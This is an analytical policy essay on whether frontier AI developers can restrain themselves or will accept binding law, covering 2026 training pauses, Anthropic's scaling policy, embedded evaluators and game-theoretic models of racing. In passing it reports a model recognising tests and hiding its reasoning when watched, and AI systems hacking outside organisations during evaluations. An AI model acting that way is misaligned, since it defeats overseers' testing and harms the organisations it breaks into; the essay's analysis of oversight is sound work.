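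A group can even reach a judgement that none of its members holds. Hernandez Flowerman uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of three employees considering whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will agree only if they think the danger is serious, the measure will work and the loss is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
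|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three vote on the conclusion, they unanimously keep the pay rise. If a chairperson takes a vote on each premise and follows the results, they give it up, because each premise gets two of the three votes. A legislature could likewise have a majority who think frontier training is dangerous, a majority who think an evaluation rule would work and a majority who think the cost is acceptable, but no majority for the rule.

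Hernandez Flowerman identifies four points at which a government's will can break. The examples about AI are added here.

- The government doesn't commit itself to its own basic aims. Polarisation can cause this, as when two parties both want public safety but block each other's bills.
- It commits itself but misjudges its options. It may write off a workable treaty as infeasible and then come to prefer what is left.
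- It judges that it ought to act and doesn't decide to. A cabinet might accept its advisers' case for an evaluation rule and never approve a bill.
- It decides to act and doesn't follow through, for instance by passing an evaluation rule and never hiring evaluators.

A weak-willed government needs a different remedy from one that opposes the rule. More argument won't help much if its members are already convinced. In the case of polarisation, Hernandez Flowerman thinks that each party may be reasoning well and that the system may be working as designed, with the filibuster and other veto points turning disagreement into inaction. Changing the procedure may then help more than persuasion would. Until the procedure changes, the government remains unlikely to try, and reformers can't count on it merely because its members approve of the rule.

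### Objections to the willingness test

Ghazavi (2023), in *Pluralising (Not Limiting) the Agent of Change*, calls Laurence's case for identifying agents perhaps the most systematic so far, but warns that it risks reproducing the status quo biases of an unjust world. A theorist who sorts candidates by ability and motivation will tend to pick people who are already powerful and organised, and may overlook those whom the existing order has kept weak and disorganised. Ghazavi wants theorists to ask how new agents could arise, and to pay more attention to ordinary people as citizens, to individuals inside states and firms, and to contributions that nobody notices until change comes suddenly.

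Laurence can partly answer this, because his test admits agents who might become willing and powers that an agent could build up. But someone has to judge what is realistic, and the most obvious evidence is how agents have behaved so far, which may bring the bias back. A movement can look feeble a year before it wins, so a lack of visible willingness is only weak evidence that an agent will never try. Theorists can't take this concession too far, though, because if they admit everyone who could conceivably act, they are back to telling "us" what to do.

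Ghazavi's point about individuals inside organisations is harder to answer. A company may officially oppose a rule that many of its safety researchers want, and calling the company unwilling then hides a possible source of change. The best response is probably to treat the employees as a separate candidate agent and ask whether they could change the company's decision or help someone outside change it.

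Sudarshan, following the philosopher Gerald Gaus, objects that a list of plausible agents may soon be out of date, because agents' actions change the circumstances that affect what they can do. Laurence replies that most injustices are fairly stable and that we have to judge the problem case by case. That reply is weaker for frontier AI, where a change of president ended the federal reporting duties. A verdict about a particular agent is still useful, but it should state when it was made.

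Sudarshan also suggests that if injustice belongs to a society's basic institutions, as John Rawls thought, all citizens share the burden of confronting it. Even if they do, some may be more likely than others to bring about a remedy.

Wiens (2022) raises a different objection in his review *Laurence, Agents of Change*. Laurence holds that the struggle against injustice should aim at a just society, and he presents this as a utopian view. Wiens thinks it is "utopian in name only", because critics of ideal theory such as Elizabeth Anderson also accept desirable long-term ends. He thinks Laurence hasn't shown why the end has to be an ideal one. Wiens found the chapter on agents one of the most illuminating in the book, and his objection doesn't affect the willingness test. Someone who wants a rule on frontier training can ask who might enact it without a theory of the perfect society.

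### From injustice to risk

Laurence built his account for injustice. He describes an injustice as wronging somebody, who then has an unmet claim on others and the standing to hold them to account. Frontier training mostly imposes a risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe never happens, it will be hard to point to anyone whom the training wronged.

The reasoning about willingness transfers easily, because an agent unwilling to try won't bring about a rule, whatever the rule is for. Even someone who thinks binding rules are a mistake could use this reasoning to predict whether they will come about. The idea that some agents are more appropriate than others is harder to transfer, because it depends partly on who is being wronged.

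To apply the whole account to frontier training, a defender would have to show that imposing the risk is itself an injustice. That requires evidence that the risk is substantial, an argument that the people exposed have a claim against bearing it without their consent, and some reason to think developers could reduce it without taking on an unfair burden. Few people think ordinary driving wrongs pedestrians, although it puts them at some risk, but a drunk driver arguably wrongs them even if he hits no one. Much of the disagreement over frontier training is about whether it is more like ordinary driving or drunk driving.

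Risk also changes people's motives. An underpaid worker notices the harm every payday, while someone exposed to a small chance of catastrophe may never feel it. But a large enough catastrophe would kill executives along with everyone else, so developers are less distant from the harm than Laurence's employers are, although developers still profit from the activity that creates the risk.

### Four grades of willingness

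An agent can be willing to accept a limit on itself but not to campaign for a rule, or the reverse. Either way, it helps to know what its willingness depends on.

An unconditionally willing developer would keep to the limit whatever its rivals did. It need not do so for ever or whatever the losses, but it would accept a real loss while its rivals remained free to exceed the limit. This grade of willingness is the most demanding and fits Laurence's account most easily.

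A conditionally willing developer would accept the limit if its rivals did too. Suppose developer A accepts unconditionally, B accepts once one rival has, and C accepts once both rivals have. A goes first, then B, then C. But if A also waits for one rival, nobody goes first, even though all three would accept the limit together. A law can solve this problem by applying to all three at once. A developer that refuses to slow down alone may therefore be sincere when it asks for a law.

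A strategically willing developer supports a rule because it serves some other aim, such as burdening smaller competitors, heading off a stricter law or reassuring investors. It acts voluntarily and may be an energetic ally. But it isn't trying to overcome an injustice, so it falls outside Laurence's definition, and its support is likely to last only as long as the rule serves its aim. Outsiders may find it very hard to distinguish from a conditionally willing developer, because both ask for a rule that covers everyone. Support for a version of the rule that burdens the developer more than its rivals would be better evidence of conditional willingness.

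Under compulsion, a developer opposes the rule but obeys to avoid the penalty. If it cares only about money, it will obey when

q × F > G

where q is the chance that someone detects and penalises a breach, F is the penalty and G is what the developer gains by the breach. Suppose a breach is worth $20 million. California's maximum of $1 million for one violation wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain, and with a 25% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed $80 million. A developer under compulsion does not have to be willing at all, but somebody else has to be willing to pass the law, look for breaches and impose the penalty.

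## Whether frontier developers can bind themselves

A frontier developer is better placed than anyone else to stop a dangerous training run, because its staff start and monitor the run and can end it the same day without waiting for a statute or a court order. A developer that tried to delay its own run would almost certainly succeed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time.

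Developers also hold most of the evidence about risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed this. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.)

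Developers can hold evidence of a danger without noticing it, though. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff discovered by going back over 141,000 evaluation runs. In OpenAI's case, the victim noticed first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. A developer can therefore learn of a danger before anyone else if it checks, but outsiders may not hear about it for months.

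### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held up its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, calls this an expensive decision of a kind AI companies almost never make.

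In the extra tests, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour there was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. By Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that required a pass would have blocked the release, but under a voluntary pause OpenAI could treat an inconclusive result as good enough.

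OpenAI paused again on 28 September. KTVU reports that it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that it said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Halting a rollout keeps a model away from customers but doesn't by itself prevent internal use. OpenAI imposed each of these limits on itself and could lift them without anyone's permission.

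Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the company gave up a lot through decisions like this one, but suspects that other legitimate considerations compelled several of them.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of a single model from November to January. No security incident triggered the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay was still in effect in early December, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January.

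Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues inside Anthropic and will make up part of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models. However, it had released updated versions of Mythos and Fable three weeks before the announcement, so it had new products to sell.

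If Anthropic's nearest American rival is three months (13 weeks) behind, a six-week delay would give up 46% of the lead. At the doubled pace that METR estimated, six weeks bring as much progress as 12 weeks did before. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace puts the equivalent between about 8 and 18 weeks. These figures are upper limits because they assume that everything stops during the delay.

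Anthropic's other new limit is a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research may go ahead. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, says the wait may get longer, and compares it to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants the law to require a wait roughly four to six times as long.

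Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws the line between capabilities research and safety research, and that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. The objection is good because much of the work serves both purposes. An engineer who uses a new model to repair shared training software helps both the safety team and the development of the next model. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge such cases, which would help if the evaluator could also see which jobs used the model.

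### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Each of these decisions responded to circumstances as they arose. A published safety policy is supposed to be more dependable, because the company says in advance what it will do. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and other developers followed. Obsolete's *Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains how such a policy works. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself or helping novices make biological weapons, and promises not to release it until it has safeguards that match the level of risk found.

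Anthropic changed one of its first promises within two years. In its 2023 policy, it sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete found that the current policy did not define ASL-4 in the way the original had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the policy still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" the company had originally promised.

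Anthropic didn't need anyone else's agreement to make the revision. The change may still have been sensible, since it is hard to write good tests for a model far more capable than any that exists.

The February 2026 change was more serious. In earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 dropped that pledge for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi reproduces, describes this as abandoning "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

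The condition fits the strategy Amodei defends in his November essay. He thinks Anthropic can induce other companies to adopt safer practices, a process he calls the "Race to the Top", and that it can do so more effectively when it is in the lead. If Anthropic pauses while its rivals are level with it, they overtake it, its influence over them shrinks, and the public still faces the risk from their models. This is a serious argument against pausing unilaterally, but a weaker one for staying in the lead no matter what, since Amodei concedes that a company behind the leader can still exert some of the same influence.

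The race to the top has had at least one success, and it did not require a law. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and within four days Altman had called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, as ABC News reported.

But the revised pledge is a weak limit on Anthropic. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a "significant" lead means more than that, the pledge will hardly ever apply. Even if every developer adopted the same condition, the pledges would restrain at most one company, since only one could have a significant lead. The pledges would restrain nobody in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

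OpenAI's safety framework has had a different kind of exception since 2025. Rodriguez reports that it lets the company consider relaxing its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. If five developers had this exception, and each had an independent 90% chance of keeping its safeguards as long as the others did, the chance that all five kept them would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one would drop its safeguards, after which the rest could drop theirs without breaking their own policies. The figures are invented, but they show that a set of conditional promises can be much less reliable than any one of them.

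A promise also depends on who decides whether its conditions have been met. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the RSP alongside her colleagues' report on Anthropic and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Her conclusion may embarrass Anthropic, but the company doesn't have to accept it. Amodei's broadest promise has no external test. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei gives no reason to think Anthropic would find this out in time and then stop.

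OpenAI made a similar promise on 30 November, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The company did at least propose a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI treats it as the nearest thing to an IQ for models and promises to publish its results. But according to UA.News, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so one company's score is hard to compare with another's. The statement also set no number at which OpenAI would have to stop.

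### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun working with this kind of access. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but it can show the material to evaluators who will tell the public what they conclude.

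Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six evaluators' work.

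METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

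Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by CNA regard as a threat to the evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. That rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest, though it doesn't forbid payment. An evaluator can also have a non-financial reason to be lenient, since a developer that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time.

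Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, and it admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. The terms Anthropic has announced cover what METR may see and publish, but they don't give METR the power to stop a training run.

The investigation METR finished in October gives some idea of what evaluators can achieve. METR published an uncomfortable conclusion about the speed of Anthropic's research that no outsider could have reached from public information. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so readers had to take part of the reasoning on trust. A Reuters report carried by CNA said that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers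 could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

In the inequality q × F > G, evaluators raise q, the chance that someone detects a breach, but add little to F, the penalty, beyond bad publicity. A statute could supply the rest of the penalty. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state's Attorney General could sue. An evaluator backed by such a statute would be far more useful than one acting alone, but the penalty would come from California.

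### Boards, trusts and the White House Accord

A company can also try to protect a safety policy by giving power to people who gain less from breaking it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of others affected by the company. This gives directors some legal protection if they choose a costly delay, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so the public can't use it to demand a delay.

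In 2023 Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to choose a majority of the board over time, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Trustees who care about safety can appoint directors who share their view, and those directors can replace a reckless chief executive, though this is a slow way to stop a training run. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

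A board's formal authority may fail in a crisis. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within a week, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but a board that couldn't enforce a dismissal would probably struggle to halt a training run that employees and investors wanted.

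The voluntary accord of 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies partly on boards too. It describes four layers of oversight, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them hacking other systems;
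- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord reaches companies that had shown less interest in outside scrutiny than Anthropic had. It also reduces the disadvantage of hiring an auditor, since rivals have promised to do the same. Yet Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards among themselves. A signatory could choose a lenient auditor, give its board committee a reassuring report and still claim to have complied.

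*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the accord's text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. OpenAI had said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

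The listing gives Anthropic a legal reason not to falsely claim a delay, because its prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentions the current delay and warns that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. However, securities law punishes a false account of the delay, not a decision to end it, so Anthropic could start pretraining early without breaking any promise that a court could enforce, as long as it reported this accurately.

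A listing also gives more shareholders standing to sue over the public purpose. In a private Delaware benefit corporation, shareholders must together hold at least 2% of the shares to sue, which would be $26 billion worth at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. In a listed one, $2 million worth is enough. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because the law gives informed and disinterested directors wide discretion over how to balance that purpose against other interests.

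Most shareholders will probably care more about returns. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but that may not mean investors accept restraint. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, as Tech Trenches points out, and index funds had to buy. Investors may also react differently to a longer delay. If a six-month pause cut the company's value by 10%, shareholders would lose $130 billion, more than the whole offering raised. Anthropic's directors could still choose the pause, but they would have to defend it to many more people than before.

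A company in this position could, in principle, bind itself more firmly by depositing money with an outside body and forfeiting it if it trained before an evaluator had approved the run. The deposit would have to be huge. If breaking the promise would gain Anthropic 1% of its value, or $13 billion, and the evaluator had a 50% chance of detecting the breach, the forfeit would have to exceed $26 billion, about a third of the proceeds of the listing. None of the pauses of 2026 carried such a penalty, and one that did would still have left rivals free to train.

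### What developers can do in each of the four jobs

Binding rules can work only if developers comply with them. In 2026, developers showed that they can postpone pretraining, interrupt reinforcement learning and keep a finished model off the market, sometimes at considerable cost. Although these pauses were voluntary, they are good evidence that a developer could obey a binding rule, and some evidence of how much delay it can survive.

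Developers are also well equipped to propose rules. They know which thresholds are measurable and which tests a model can recognize as tests, and governments listen to them. Amodei's proposals for legislation drew on limits that Anthropic was already trying out. Voluntary trials can reveal problems with a limit before a legislature copies it. One such problem is the difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities research during the 14-day wait.

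Enacting binding rules is much harder for developers. A developer can adopt a policy for itself, but it can repeal the policy by the same procedure, as Anthropic did with part of its pledge to pause. It might do so largely because of competition. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The companies could make contracts with one another, subject to antitrust law, but no court will enforce the accord they signed.

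A developer that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, but it still decides what happens if they find a breach. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Developers can therefore restrain themselves, but they can't create a binding rule on their own. To be bound by a rule it can't revoke, a developer needs someone else to have the power to penalise it. The developer can help create that power or resist it.

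## Whether frontier developers are willing to be bound by law

A developer may be unwilling to slow down alone but still want a law that slows everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their position roughly this way. Their credibility depends on what each would gain if its rivals slowed down too, and on what each has asked legislators to write into law.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to restrain their training or race. The payoffs are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit and safety. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that restrains alone gets 0, because it falls behind and its rival's models still endanger everyone. A developer that races while the other restrains gets T.

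| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets T |
| A races | A gets T, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Take T = 3 first, and let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. A can expect

restraining: 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

A developer does better by holding back when 4p > 2 + p, where p is thechance it gives the other developer of holding back. This means p must be above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both developers prefer holding back together to any other outcome, but if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back, both will race.

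If T = 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraining, whatever the value of p. A therefore races even when it is certain that B will restrain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so more trust in B would not change A's choice.

A law can change either game. If a developer that races is caught with probability q and penalized by f, the expected value of racing falls by q × f. Restraint is hardest to secure when the other developer races, because restraint then yields 0 and racing yields 2 − (q × f). Restraint is the better choice in that case only if q × f is above 2. An expected penalty that large is also enough when the other developer restrains itself, because racing then yields less than 3 even in the prisoner's dilemma, while restraint yields 4.

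Weaker laws can still help. In the assurance game, an expected penalty of 1 lowers the trust that A needs from 2/3 to 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, an expected penalty of 1 achieves nothing, but a penalty of 1.5 turns the dilemma into an assurance game. Each developer then restrains itself if it thinks the other is more likely than not to restrain itself too.

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, each developer gets 4 under a law that works and 2 in a free race. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would cheat on any voluntary deal, but it has as much reason to ask for a law as a developer in an assurance game, so asking for one doesn't reveal which game it is in. A better clue is whether the developer would hold back once outsiders could verify what its rivals were doing, even without penalties, since verification alone could be enough in an assurance game.

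The real situation is harder. If A has four rivals who decide independently, and restraint is worthwhile only when all four restrain, A needs to put each one's chance of restraining at just over 90% to reach the same overall 2/3. Secrecy also lowers q. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. It compares this problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance.

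Developers also disagree about risk. The payoff of 2 for a joint race includes some chance of catastrophe. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary might put the payoff at 5, and would then sincerely oppose the law. The same article describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that lets such judgements vary. In the scenario called "Trust", both sides prefer to pause, but each fears that the other would take advantage of its pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The article interprets Amodei as expecting Subversion from China. A domestic statute can't penalise a Chinese developer, which is one reason he asks for tighter export controls as well as regulation at home. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that he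 wants Congress to pass.

### What Anthropic has asked for

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI", which amounts to conditional willingness. He thought regulation was the most effective method because it would cover companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. But because legislation is slow, he also wanted companies to start setting standards together in the meantime, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

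His November essay turned this into five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessment.** A developer would assess the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
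- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them. They could be officials or work for licensed private organisations.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This is the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successors, probably with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with each, and would block models that passed a threshold without them.

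According to UA.News, Amodei considers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to new capabilities as an alternative to the last principle, but prefers the power to block. The agency would then depend on its tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, think nobody can yet determine a model's future dangers reliably enough. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

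The proposed wait may also be too short for its purpose. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the wait into the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI progress might accelerate. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The delay is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is about a third of the one-year minimum Amodei had in mind. These estimates come from a single model, and his proposal would let the agency lengthen the wait, but a developer could comply with the initial rule without slowing down very much.

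Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. In June 2026 it published a framework for developers who train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would let an agency block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. The draft bill followed in October. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, it would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

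The draft is much more cautious than the November essay about stopping a model.

| | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may block | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An unacceptable risk, or capabilities above a threshold without matching safeguards |
| Causes covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or a model escaping control | These and other national-security risks |
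| Who decides | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | An agency, under a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides some on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

Under the draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading developers had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The damage from the July attack on Hugging Face therefore wouldn't have met the threshold, and the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was imminent.

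UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that the bad reaction led one of Anthropic's top lobbyists to publicly promise to revise the draft, including the part on state laws. Amodei's November position on state laws is nearly the opposite of the draft's. thezvi quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", and that companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

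### OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes two shared standards. The first would set limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and these limits could rise over time. The second would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

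OpenAI also says in the statement that it wants common standards because it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. In the game's terms, OpenAI doesn't know p. But UA.News notes that the statement doesn't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the standards. If nobody enforces a standard, f is zero, and the standard would be enough only in an assurance game with a good deal of trust.

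Support from other developers is weaker. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk both endorsed a version of Amodei's September proposal within hours. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, so his support extends only to a limit on release. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

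In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its refusal is mainly evidence of its attitude to regulation.

### Lobbying and election money

Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal disclosures. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and much of Meta's agenda is unrelated to frontier training. The figures show which companies can reach the most legislators, but not what their lobbyists asked for.

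Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups that receive the money state their aims. Leading the Future, a political action committee set up in August 2025, started with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports a single light national framework in place of state laws, and the first candidate it campaigned against was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then, Meta had committed $65 million to backing candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections.

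Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the company's statement on shared standards, but he had also helped to fund Leading the Future's campaign against a legislator who had written some such standards into law. He gave the money personally, and OpenAI isn't responsible for everything he does with his own money. The two actions aren't strictly inconsistent, because someone can want strict federal rules and no state ones, but Leading the Future doesn't campaign for strict federal rules.

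Anthropic's $20 million donation went to the side that its essays support, but this is modest evidence that the company is willing to be bound by law. The donation equals about 0.025% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised on the stock market nine months later, and a company could spend that much on its reputation alone. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, gives more weight to what Anthropic's lobbyists have done in Congress. In a post that Common Dreams reproduced, he wrote that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and concluded that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He thinks those actions fit a company that wants as little democratic oversight as possible while it races. The donation doesn't fit that description well, but it commits Anthropic to much less than a bill would.

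### Whether pacing is a cartel

The two-developer game doesn't specify why each company gets 4 from joint restraint. It might equally be because restraint is safer or because it saves both companies money.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues for the second explanation. The leading developers lose money because each must keep training bigger models to stop the others from overtaking it. If they all slow down, they can cut that spending without falling behind one another. To use invented figures, if two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training that mostly cancels out the other's, a rule that halves the spending saves each of them $5 billion a year, while their customers wait longer for better models. Regulation also has fixed costs, which a large company can more easily afford than a new one.

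The article gives two precedents. Gerard Swope, president of General Electric during the Great Depression, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high, and his plan influenced Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration. Railway companies had earlier lobbied for published rates because secret discounts were undermining their agreements. With the rates public, each railway could see whether the others were cheating. According to the article, embedded evaluators would similarly let each AI developer see whether the others were cheating.

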